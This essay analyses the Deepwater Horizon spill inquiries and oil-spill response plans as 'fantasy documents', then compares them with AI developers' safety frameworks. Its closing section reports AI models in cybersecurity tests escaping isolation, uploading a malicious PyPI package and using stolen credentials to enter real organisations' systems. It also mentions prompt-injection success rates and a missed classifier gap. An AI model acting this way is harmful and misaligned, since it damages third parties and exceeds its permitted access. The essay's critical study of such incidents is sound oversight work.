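
### What the commission recommended

Many of the recommendations dealt with who reads a response plan. The MMS had approved plans alone, shared few of them with other agencies, and not made them public even after approval. The commission wanted the Coast Guard, EPA and NOAA to review and approve every plan, and wanted plans to be open to public comment and published afterwards. Reviewers would have to verify that an operator could do what its plan described. The Interior Department would also have to use operators' worst-case figures in its environmental reviews, which would have meant considering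 BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day alongside the 4,600-barrel spill that the MMS had studied.

An operator would have to show that its containment equipment was ready to deploy and, before drilling, that it suited the particular well. Companies would also have to design wells with containment in mind. At Macondo, BP had not considered how the well's rupture disks might complicate closing it after a blowout. The government would keep its own experts in source control and flow measurement, and the company responsible for a spill would have to give them the data they needed.

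The commission wanted Congress to guarantee funding for spill research, at or above the level in the Oil Pollution Act, so that funding would not dwindle as it did after the Exxon Valdez. A fee on companies with offshore leases could pay for this. Some in the industry argued that more research would achieve little, because no technology will ever collect more than a fraction of a large spill. The commission called this speculative, since nobody had invested enough to find out. Within months of the blowout, engineers came up with promising beach-cleaning machines, subsea dispersant systems and burning techniques.

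It also proposed an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, whose director would serve a fixed term that did not coincide with the president's. The agency would require a "safety case" for high-risk wells, as regulators do in the North Sea. In a safety case, the operator and rig owner assess the hazards of a specific operation and explain how they will manage them, contractors included.

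### What became of the recommendations

The commission dissolved after reporting, but its former members formed Oil Spill Commission Action to track the results. The table draws on the group's *Assessing Progress* (2012) and its 2013 sequel of the same name, and adds later developments.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An independent safety agency | The Interior Department separated leasing from safety in 2011, without full independence, and reunited them in 2026 |
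| Approval of plans by the Coast Guard, EPA and NOAA | By 2012 the department had signed agreements letting the Coast Guard and NOAA take part in reviews, but their role in approval was not yet formal |
| Containment equipment ready to deploy | The department required it for deepwater wells; by 2013 Gulf operators shared three capping systems, and BP had a fourth |
| New regulations for response plans | Unfinished as of May 2026, according to GAO |
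| Higher limits on liability and on payments from the federal spill fund | Congress had not acted by April 2013 |
| Offshore regulation paid for by industry fees | Congress raised inspection fees but had not made the program self-funding by April 2013 |
| 80 percent of water pollution penalties for restoring the Gulf | Congress passed the RESTORE Act in June 2012, but the money can also go to economic development |

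Companies and the Interior Department moved fairly quickly on changes they could make themselves, but changes that needed an act of Congress or a formal new regulation mostly stalled. BSEE has also done well with advice it could follow alone. By 2022 it had carried out six of the eight recommendations the department's inspector general made in 2018, according to *BSEE Oil Spill Preparedness*.

Some of the successes also had weaknesses. The former commissioners warned in 2012 that a containment system might take several weeks to deploy. NOAA could now help review plans, but it had not received a budget increase like BSEE's. Congress had not written the separation of leasing and safety into law by 2013, and Stevenson reported that the Interior Secretary was able to end it by order in 2026.

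In 2012 the former commissioners also gave the administration a B, industry a C+ and Congress a D, according to Schrope's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* (2012). A year later, they gave the administration a B, industry a B− and Congress a D+, according to Efstathiou's *Panel Report Card*. Some officials complained that letter grades were too simple for such complicated work, although Interior Secretary Salazar agreed with the criticism of Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012).

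Industry's better grade in 2013 partly reflected a year without a major spill, after three in the year before. That is a poor reason to raise a grade for preparedness, because a year without a major spill mostly shows that nothing tested the equipment. The group also gave credit for work in progress, optimistically assuming that the agencies would finish it. Oceana (2012), a conservation group, was much harsher and gave failing grades in six of the commission's nine areas. Oceana probably undervalued the new containment equipment, but the assumption that the agencies would finish their work proved wrong for the response plan regulations.

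### The Coast Guard's review

The U.S. Coast Guard had ordered its own review on 14 June 2010, while the well was still flowing. A retired vice admiral led a team from federal agencies and four states, with advisers from the oil industry, spill contractors and conservation groups. The team looked only at preparedness and the response, and the Coast Guard's rules for such reviews barred it from assigning blame. The commission's staff joined the team's interviews, so the two inquiries shared some evidence and their agreement is not entirely independent.

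In its section on the worst-case scenario, the team examined BP's regional plan, the Macondo exploration plan and a separate plan for oil stored aboard the rig. It concluded that, on paper, BP's arrangements should have been enough to contain the oil and prevent significant environmental damage. The well flowed at far less than the rate BP had planned for, yet it overwhelmed BP's contractors and the extra equipment from around the country and abroad.

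The team blamed the recovery formula, the lack of equipment for source control, and the length of the spill, which strained resources in a way none of the plans had accounted for. Another problem it identified was that responders, for safety, kept skimmers out of a zone extending five miles around the crowded well site. Much of the freshest and thickest oil presumably surfaced there.

The government's plan for southeast Louisiana was no more realistic. Its worst case was a million-barrel spill from a tanker hitting an offshore structure. It also included a well blowout, but only at 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, at most about a third of Macondo's initial flow. BP's regional plan assumed a blowout at least twelve times as large, and nobody had reconciled the two.

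The committee responsible for the government plan was supposed to meet every year but had met only seven times in ten years. Under a 2007 agreement with the MMS, the Coast Guard could comment on any operator's plan but not reject it, and it did not comment on BP's. Many of the Coast Guard staff the team interviewed had never seen BP's plan, though they held prominent positions in the response.

The team wanted operators to supply enough data about the reservoir and well for someone else to check the worst-case flow, with confidential details removed from the public copy. It also wanted them to plan for containing and recovering oil until a relief well or some other method stopped the flow. Under that standard, BP would have had to plan for about three months of operations instead of the 30 days the existing rules required.

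The review praised parts of the response, including controlled burning. Crews carried out 411 burns. On 18 June alone they burned about 2.5 million gallons (60,000 barrels), which was roughly a day's flow from the well and about 30 times what skimmers collected on an average day. Conditions were rarely that good, but the plans probably should have given burning more attention.

### Where the inquiries disagreed

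The commission wrote that the response capacity in the industry's plans did not exist, while the Coast Guard's team found that more capacity reached the scene than BP's plan required. Both statements are true if the commission meant the ability to recover as much oil as the plans claimed. If it meant equipment, its wording is misleading, because the skimmers existed.

They also differed over dispersants. EPA intervened during the response because it was concerned about toxicity and the amounts being used, and spraying stopped for a time. The Coast Guard's team thought this might have let more oil reach the coast, and that EPA and NOAA should have settled such questions long before. The commission agreed that the government had not done enough research but considered the officials' decisions reasonable, given what they knew.

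The inquiries disagreed most about who should run the response to a huge spill. The Coast Guard's team reported a general consensus that the existing system, in which the company was mainly responsible for containing and removing its oil, was sound. The team wanted more money and stronger oversight. The commission thought the company should pay but that the federal government had to be in charge, with separate procedures for spills of this size. The Coast Guard had an interest in defending a system it helped run, but its team was also quite critical of the service, and complained that lessons from earlier spills had not led to lasting changes.

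### Who was responsible

The case against BP is strongest for the blowout itself. In 2014 Judge Barbier found BP grossly negligent and assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. BP also did much to weaken the response. Its staff calculated the worst-case figure, and its reservoir engineers and crisis managers reviewed the plan before BP filed it. BP knew about well capping from Alaska, and it lied about the flow after the accident. The regulations were only a minimum, and BP understood its well better than any regulator could.

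BP's conduct does not explain why four other large companies had filed nearly the same plan as BP and relied on many of the same contractors. None of them had a capping stack ready for a deepwater blowout either, and the skimmers would have been just as ineffective if the accident had happened at a Chevron well.

The industry had also resisted rules that might have exposed the danger earlier. Under several administrations, the MMS tried to require each operator to manage safety through a documented system that also covered its contractors. Companies opposed this, and the agency did not adopt the rule until after the spill. Companies also helped defeat a proposal to collect more data on accidents, so they were not legally required to report near misses.

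Offshore drilling in the United States had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate. More dangerous work should normally produce more of both, so the commission suspected that companies were not reporting many of the injuries.

Executives at other companies insisted that they would have drilled the well more safely. Even if they were right, that would show only that their companies would have avoided causing a blowout, not that they were prepared for one. Halliburton and Transocean also worked for other operators, so their mistakes were not a problem for BP alone.

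One can also argue that companies will always be tempted to save money on guarding against rare disasters, and that a regulator's job is to stop them. No federal rule specified how to carry out the pressure test that the crew misread, or what counted as passing. The commission found that the MMS was short of money and technical expertise, and that political demand for lease revenue pushed it to favor production over safety.

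The MMS was a weak regulator, partly because of outside pressure. The agency had itself proposed the safety rules that were never adopted. It dropped its proposal on accident data after the White House budget office sided with the industry, which had complained about the cost. The industry also got politicians to intervene to shorten the time for reviewing plans and permits.

The planning rules explain the most about the response. A company could have followed all of them and still had no way to stop a deepwater blowout quickly. The Coast Guard's team also noted that the rules did not necessarily encourage companies to choose the most efficient recovery equipment. A company that bought better equipment would have spent more and received the same approval as BP.

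BP's compliance with the rules only partly excuses it, since nothing prevented it from doing more than they required. BP bears most of the blame for the blowout. The response failed mainly because the rules were poor and the industry and the regulator were content with them.

### The defense of the 1990 law

Most of those rules were MMS regulations, not part of the Oil Pollution Act, which has admirers. In Offshore Engineer in August 2026, Jeffrey Lewis, a lawyer at Cozen O'Connor, ranked the Act among the "best thought out and smartly crafted environmental statutes" of the modern era. In his headline, he described it as a law that had worked better than anyone could have imagined.

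There is a good case that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 succeeded if its purpose was to organize and pay for a response. Before 1990, the federal cleanup fund depended on appropriations from Congress. The Act's fund had its own income from a tax on oil, which at the time was eight cents a barrel. The Act also required the company responsible for a spill to pay for the cleanup, and BP did. BP also put $20 billion in escrow to compensate people and businesses. The command structure worked well. The Coast Guard's team found that BP's staff and federal officers cooperated effectively, and it saw no sign of the collusion that some reporters had suspected.

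Funding for the Deepwater Horizon response and claims depended heavily on BP's wealth. The Oil Pollution Act capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. BP's escrow fund was more than 260 times the cap, and BP agreed to it years before any court had ruled on negligence. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund could pay at most $1 billion in claims for a single spill. Operators had to prove that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, and even the upper figure was less than a tenth of what BP spent on source control alone.

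Graham and Reilly thought that a smaller company might well have gone bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage. The Act had therefore not guaranteed the compensation that people in the Gulf received, which depended on the well belonging to a company as large as BP. They also argued that the Act's low liability limits gave companies little incentive to improve safety. They wanted Congress to raise the limits significantly but acknowledged that very high ones could drive competent smaller companies out of the Gulf.

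The command structure had weaknesses too. Declaring a spill of national significance did little except allow the government to appoint a National Incident Commander. State and local politicians, who were used to running hurricane responses, often didn't know how the spill system worked and pressed for projects of their own. The worst example was a chain of sand barriers off Louisiana, the most expensive measure in the response. Officials approved it at BP's expense, mainly because of local demand. Workers had finished about 6 percent of the project when BP capped the well, and the barriers trapped little more than 1,000 barrels of oil, about half of what skimmers collected in an average day.

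The Act did worst at getting companies to prepare in advance, which was the reason for requiring plans. Skimming and burning together removed less than a tenth of the oil, and the equipment that finally stopped the flow was not in BP's plan. Lewis could fairly reply that this was the fault of the MMS, which wrote the detailed rules, and of Congress, which never provided the research money the Act had authorized. But the Act itself contained the liability cap, which weakened one of the main reasons for a company to prepare.

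The Act created citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet in Alaska, where they work with the oil industry on behalf of nearby communities. Lewis particularly admires this part of the law, but it did not apply in the Gulf. The commission wanted a similar council there, with access to operators' records. Companies and agencies that rejected the council's advice would have to explain why in writing. Congress left the council out of the RESTORE bill it was considering in 2012.

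## Whether such plans are written to be used

The official inquiries mostly treated the response plans as failed attempts to prepare for a spill. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke had already suggested that organizations write some disaster plans to convince other people, and perhaps themselves, that a danger is under control. He called such plans fantasy documents.

A fantasy document is a plan in which an organization claims control over a disaster it cannot really control. One of Clarke's examples is the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war. Officials had worked out who would take over from managers who died, but members of Congress wondered who would be left to write letters or pay bills, according to Guillén's (2001) review of the book.

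The people who write a fantasy document may believe it, so it isn't necessarily a lie. During the Macondo spill, in University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke accused oil companies and governments of a "huge charade" but added that "they may well believe in it". A fantasy document also differs from a simple mistake. A company has no reason to keep a wrong telephone number in its plan, but an unrealistic recovery figure helps it win approval. A plan can also fail without being a fantasy. A fire department that has put out hundreds of warehouse fires may still lose a warehouse, but it had good reason to think its plan would work.

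In practice, fantasy and lie are hard to tell apart. Clarke told Grist (2010) that he once gave a talk on the subject to regulators and oil industry people, who disliked it. Afterwards, as he waited for a cab, a man quietly agreed with him but added that "we kind of have to pretend" something can be done about a spill.

### Clarke's argument

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. An organization that wants to do something dangerous has to show that it could control the consequences.
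2. Nobody has the experience or equipment to control a really large accident.
3. Planners therefore treat the large accident as a bigger version of a small one that they know how to handle.
4. Experts and officials accept the comparison and approve the plan.
5. The approved plan reassures everyone, and the organization prepares less than it otherwise would.

Much depends on which familiar problem planners use for comparison. Electric utilities, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters. Their long experience with storms would be of little use for evacuating Long Island after a meltdown. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the Shoreham nuclear plant there, thought that such plans also help explain why organizations running high-risk technology learn so little.

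Clarke doesn't think executives produce these plans alone. As Guillén explains, the plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters.

### The plan for Prince William Sound

Clarke came up with the term while studying the Exxon Valdez spill. The tanker had loaded its oil at a terminal run by Alyeska, a consortium of seven oil companies that included BP. Alaskan law barred the terminal from operating without an approved spill plan, and in its 1987 plan Alyeska took responsibility for the first response to a spill in Prince William Sound.

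According to Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), maps and equipment lists filled perhaps two-thirds of Alyeska's 248-page plan. Alyeska also described how it would respond to spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels. The Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels. The table shows what Alyeska expected to happen to the oil.

| What happens to the oil | 4,000-barrel spill | 200,000-barrel spill |
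|---|---|---|
| Crews recover it at sea | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Crews recover it from the shore | 37.5 percent | 15 percent |
| It evaporates or weathers | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| It disperses | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| It stays in the environment | 2.5 percent | 5 percent |

Alyeska expected to recover about the same share of both spills, 62.5 percent of the smaller and 65 percent of the larger, though the larger was fifty times the size. The 50 percent it expected to recover at sea was very optimistic, even though it included oil that crews would first wash off the rocks. GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) reports that Coast Guard officials said 10 to 15 percent was typically the best anyone could expect after a major spill. An expert who assisted GAO thought that crews could have recovered only 35 to 45 percent, even in ideal conditions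 and with all the extra equipment available by August 1989.

The conditions in Alyeska's scenarios were close to ideal. The small spill happened at six in the morning on 22 June, when it hardly gets dark in Alaska, with waves under two feet and a wind of 8 knots. For the large spill, Alyeska kept the sea the same and reduced the wind to 5 knots. Communications never failed and every agency cooperated. The oil came from a failed cargo tank, and Alyeska explicitly left out other possibilities "such as collision".

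The Exxon Valdez hit a reef at night, with snow on the ground. Alyeska's target for the initial response was five hours, but it had unloaded the boom from its response barge, and reloading it delayed the barge by ten hours. There were 4,000 gallons of dispersant on hand, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. Alyeska officials told GAO that they had equipped the company only for the "most likely" spill, which they put at 1,000 to 2,000 barrels.

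Alyeska's vice president, Theo Polasek, defended the company before a state commission, saying that the scenarios were illustrations and that nobody should have read them as "promises" or "guarantees". In his statement, which is in the files of the Alaska Legislature, he pointed out that the state had ordered Alyeska to include the 200,000-barrel case. Reviewers also knew that even the small spill, in perfect weather, would put oil on the shore. In January 1989, Alyeska had recovered about 95 percent of a 1,700-barrel spill in the harbor.

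Some of this is fair, since regulators who demand and approve a scenario share the blame for its contents. But the National Wildlife Federation's *Tragedy in Alaska* notes that the plan's provisions had the force of law once the state approved them, so Alyeska could hardly treat them all as illustrations. Polasek also said the large scenario relied on extensive burning and chemical dispersants, yet Alyeska's percentages add up to 100 without including either. The harbor spill helps Clarke's case more than Polasek's because, although it provided real experience, it was less than a hundredth the size of the spill in the scenario.

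### Clarke's argument and the Gulf plans

To drill, BP had to show that it could control a spill, through either an approved plan or a written certification that it was ready. However, Clarke describes fantasy documents as a way of persuading outsiders, and few outsiders read BP's plan. The MMS did not publish it, and many of the Coast Guard staff who worked on the response had never seen it. The plan's approval, rather than its contents, reassured people, so hardly anyone needed to read it.

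The claim that nobody can control such a disaster is only partly true of the Gulf spill. Clarke was right about cleaning up the oil. In his essay for the University of Chicago Press, he defined a successful response as one that recovers 20 percent of the oil, said that no response on open water had ever done so, and predicted that BP's would fail too. Skimmers recovered 3 to 4 percent. The total rises to about 20 percent if it includes the oil BP captured at the well, but the captured oil never reached open water. Clarke was less accurate in calling burning trivial, since it removed more oil than the skimmers did.

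Clarke told Grist that "there's nothing much that can be done" about a large spill at sea, but BP could have prepared to stop the well by building a capping stack in advance from existing technology. Its plan therefore concealed a gap that no company could have closed as well as one that BP could have closed with money. The second gap is worse for BP's reputation but more encouraging for regulators, because they can require equipment that companies are able to build.

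Clarke guessed that BP had assumed shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he admitted that he lacked the details. He was largely right. BP tried a top kill, which crews had used only on shallower wells, and the MMS had expected ordinary cleanup methods to work. He was wrong to guess that BP had never modeled anything close to a worst case. BP's worst-case estimate for Macondo was more than twice the actual flow, but it planned to respond much as it would to a small spill.

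The MMS approved the five companies' plans, and federal and state agencies had helped negotiate the recovery formula that made the equipment look sufficient.

The last step of the argument, that the plan reduces real preparation, has the least evidence. BP did cite its approved plan as proof that it was ready for a blowout at Macondo, so the plan was reassuring. But that doesn't show that BP would have bought a capping stack if it had never written a plan. Guillén criticizes Clarke's book for wavering between saying that fantasy documents have no effect and saying that they make organizations less vigilant. He suspects that they do reduce vigilance, but wanted better support for the claim.

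Skinner and Reilly (1989) wrote in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, their report to the President, that the Alaskan plans "arguably served to reinforce a dangerous complacency". "Arguably" is about as strong as the evidence allows, because people in Valdez had another reason to be complacent: nothing major had gone wrong in the pipeline's first 12 years. Reilly later led the commission on Deepwater Horizon with Bob Graham.

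### Parts of the plans that people used

Responders used a good deal of what was in BP's plan. The contractors arrived with their skimmers, and the command structure worked. RSIS (2010) pointed out in a commentary, "Paper Plans", that BP had planned for such an emergency. In Alaska, Alyeska's plan guided the response for about a day until Exxon took over. Alyeska had listed 136 sensitive places to protect and calculated how much boom they would need.

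Clarke's label is therefore more useful for particular claims than for whole documents. It applies to BP's claim to be ready for a deepwater blowout, but not to its arrangements for calling its contractors, which were usable.

Alyeska planned to protect Sawmill Bay, which has an important salmon hatchery, but it had not worked out how many people or how much time it would need to put its boom in place. For several days no major organization put boom there. Fishers from Cordova asked Exxon and then the state to do it, without success, so they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out themselves.

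Planning may also help people even if the plan turns out to be wrong. Eriksson and McConnell, in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that the quality of planning doesn't by itself determine the quality of the response. Sticking too closely to a plan can also do harm. Svensson (2024), in *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach*, describes research by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic, who identified eleven indicators of how crisis managers judge performance. All eleven concerned rationalization, control, or following routines and plans. The researchers thought managers would do better if they expected unclear events and were more willing to depart from the plan.

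Macondo supports this up to a point, since engineers stopped the flow with equipment that was not in BP's plan, but they took 87 days to do it. Planning also mainly benefits the people who do it, and BP had a contractor write its plan. The command structure, which BP's own staff had practiced, worked better.

### Cost and weak enforcement

A simpler explanation for bad plans is that preparation costs money and nobody made the companies spend it. Valdez had a 24-hour spill response team until 1981, when those in authority eliminated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Set Aside That Optimism If We Want to Avoid Disaster*. The Coast Guard told GAO that it had no authority to check, before a spill, whether a company was prepared. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission concluded that "enforcement zeal declined" in the years before the accident and that both government and industry became complacent.

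Clarke thought greed was a real motive behind the Alaskan plan but not a sufficient explanation, because the state had approved the plan and the Coast Guard had weakened its own monitoring of ships. This is a good reply to anyone who blames only the companies, but a weaker one to someone who also blames the regulators, since lax enforcement could explain the approval too.

Cost and enforcement explain most of what happened in the Gulf. The companies had no capping stack ready for a deepwater blowout when the rules didn't require one, and they obtained containment equipment once the Interior Department required it. If the main problem had been that organizations cannot admit the limits of their control, the new requirement might have led only to more paperwork.

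Cost is a weaker explanation for why the MMS accepted a recovery capacity of 491,721 barrels a day, when spill experts had known for twenty years that skimmers collect only a small part of a large spill. Clarke plausibly argues that an official who said so publicly would have had to tell people that drilling risked a spill nobody could clean up, and would have given opponents "a big political opportunity".

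Spiked's *Why BP is not very slick in an emergency* (2010) blamed the rules, arguing that companies get credit for following the right process whatever the result. The MMS had both this problem and weak enforcement. It gave operators detailed instructions on what a plan should contain but asked for very little evidence that the plan would work.

### Spotting a fantasy before the disaster

It is easy to call a plan a fantasy once it has failed. In Clarke's favor, he wrote about oil spill plans long before Macondo, and he named industries that he thinks plan well, such as chemicals and airlines. But a dozen or so case studies can't show how many equally unrealistic plans never faced a disaster, or worked well enough when they did. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, also applies the term to many of the reports that officials write after disasters, arguing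 that they are written to prove that someone has "done something". If both a plan and the inquiry into its failure can be fantasies, the term needs a criterion for deciding which documents are not.

A reasonable test is whether a plan's claims change when the ability they describe changes. An airline that loses its only flight simulator has to change its training plan. Alyeska kept its five-hour target when it took the boom off its barge. BP's calculated recovery capacity would have been the same in a storm, in thin oil, or with half the skimmers working on another company's spill.

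A reviewer could have checked this in several ways without waiting for a blowout, most easily by comparing the plan with past spills. A reviewer in 2009 could have done so with GAO's 1989 report. At the Coast Guard's recovery rate of 10 to 15 percent, BP's skimmers would have recovered 25,000 to 37,500 of the 250,000 barrels a day from its exploratory well, leaving more than 200,000 barrels a day in the water.

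The reviewer could also have asked how long BP would need to stop the flow and what equipment it would use. BP's only real backup was a relief well, which the MMS itself estimated could take up to 120 days, four times as long as the operations BP had to discuss.

Environment Hawai`i's *The Coast Guard's Nightmare* (1990) described a Coast Guard scenario for a supertanker accident at 3:30 in the morning, in high waves and rain, with almost no visibility. A planner who starts with those conditions at least has to consider what the crews would do if they couldn't skim, which Alyeska's planners did not have to do because they assumed a calm June morning.

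Surprise visits and telephone calls also take little effort. An inspector who visited Valdez shortly before the grounding would have found the barge without its boom. An afternoon of calls would have revealed the disconnected phone numbers in BP's plan, although BP's skimmers would have passed an inspection.

Finally, a company that intends to use its plan should change it after a bad drill. Skinner and Reilly found that Alyeska had held exercises but made poor use of the critiques. One critic had warned that Alyeska's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill, but the coordinator did not go there with the Coast Guard when the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

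By these tests, BP's 2009 plan was usable for notifying agencies, calling contractors and organizing a large response, but it was symbolic as a plan for stopping a deepwater blowout quickly or recovering most of the oil. A reviewer could have concluded this before April 2010, but could not have predicted how badly the response would go, because that also depended on the weather and on what engineers could improvise.

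Alyeska predicted that it would recover half the oil at sea, and anyone could compare that prediction with the record. BP gave no such estimate, which made its plan harder to test in this respect and is itself a warning sign.

In *A plan for (certain) failure*, Brown and Eriksson (2008) acknowledge that emergency plans serve to reassure organizations, policy makers and the public, and discuss how to make them more realistic. In a realistic plan, BP would have admitted that skimmers would probably recover no more than about a tenth of the oil and that a relief well could take three months. The rules allowed BP to write that, but the MMS would then have had to decide whether to let BP drill anyway.

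## Comparison with risk plans written by AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI systems also write plans for catastrophes their work might cause, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. As with BP's response plan, outsiders have to judge these plans mostly by reading them, because no such catastrophe has happened and the companies hold most of the evidence.

Researchers who assess AI developers' risk plans usually borrow standards from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The comparison with oil spill plans is an inference from the two sets of documents and is much stronger on some points than on others.

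### AI safety frameworks and their legal status

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The company names the dangers it will test for and explains what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Ideally, the policy sets if-then rules. For example, if a model passes a certain score on tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks, the company must either show that its safeguards meet a matching standard or pause development or release.

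The first of these frameworks date from 2023, and more companies published them after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that now refer to the frameworks. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a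 violation is unclear.

The European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Offshore regulators had more control before drilling began than AI regulators have before a model is released. *How Deepwater Offshore Drillers Have Failed* (2019) describes the offshore system as a bargain in which companies got access to public resources and agreed to prevent or limit damage. AI developers need no lease, and they can release a model without waiting for a regulator to approve their framework. Because California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, they also have a reason to promise little. BP's promise to respond "to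 the maximum extent practicable", for example, would have been very hard to break.

### Graded reviews of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored highest with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The table gives the median score for each part of a framework, and the score a company would get by copying whichever competitor did best on each criterion.

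| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Overall | 18 percent | 54 percent |

The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments its competitors have already made, so inexperience only partly excuses the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow from other industries. The National Commission thought offshore safety depended above all on the commitment of the chief executive and the board. In the AI frameworks, the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero.

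These grades measure only whether companies have made commitments in writing. The researchers could not check how good the commitments were or whether the companies kept them. BP's response plan, which followed the MMS's outline, might have scored fairly well in such a review, although the AI criteria are more demanding because they require measurable thresholds.

### Severe risks and unfinished safeguards

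BP named a very large spill and listed skimmers that could not have collected it. The closest equivalent in the AI frameworks is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against this were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described open research directions instead.

An AI developer that says in its framework that it is still researching a safeguard is more honest than BP was about its recovery capacity, because the developer doesn't claim to have the safeguard already. But a reader can't tell from such a framework whether the developer will be ready in time.

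AI companies have done more to guard against misuse. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help someone make biological weapons. They did this before any disaster, whereas the oil industry built its deepwater containment systems after the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

The protections are still imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time when given ten tries. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name.

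### Capability tests as a proxy

Offshore regulators used a skimmer's pumping rate as a proxy for the oil it would recover. AI companies mostly measure what a model can do, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is only a proxy for the hazard. To estimate the actual risk, a company would also need to know who might misuse the model, how they would do it and how much harm would follow.

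The parallel between capability scores and skimmer ratings is slightly loose. Capability scores are more like BP's worst-case discharge figure, because both measure the danger, whereas a skimmer's rating measures the protection against it. BP's figure was too high, which did no harm in itself, but an AI company that underestimates its model's capabilities could wrongly conclude that it needs no further safeguards.

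The evidence in an AI developer's risk report can be weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Its argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the usual tests were no longer hard enough for its models, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) criticized the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model's release.

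### Shared wording and shared suppliers

The comparison is weakest on copied text. The twelve frameworks' grades range from 8 to 34 percent, and combining their best practices gives a score well above any of them. Identical frameworks would all get the same grade, and combining them would not improve it, so the AI developers' commitments must differ considerably.

The frameworks share vague wording and some of the same omissions. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Several also measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Judge Barbier likewise found that BP had followed industry practice in having no capping stack.

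Shared suppliers may matter more than shared wording, as they did in the Gulf. Anthropic reported that four of its models broke into real computer systems during faulty tests. One outside firm built all of those tests.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company later found a fourth incident.

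Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The test therefore affected real systems, as an offshore spill drill would if it released real oil.

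At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that their behavior was reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

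Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what developers intend) this severe. The company pointed out that the models never tried to hide their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task, and that it had deliberately switched off the safeguards it puts on its products. Those are good reasons not to treat the incidents as a small version of a catastrophe, but they don't excuse the failure of checks that were supposed to find this kind of behavior.

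The incidents are also relevant to whether a company could stop a model that was doing harm. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered one January 2026 run in August, which suggests that noticing a problem might take months. The offshore rules required an estimate of the time needed to detect and stop a pipeline leak, and an AI framework could include a similar estimate for a model acting outside its limits.

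Pausing development is closer to suspending drilling than to capping a well, so a commitment to pause would not have helped once a test was running.

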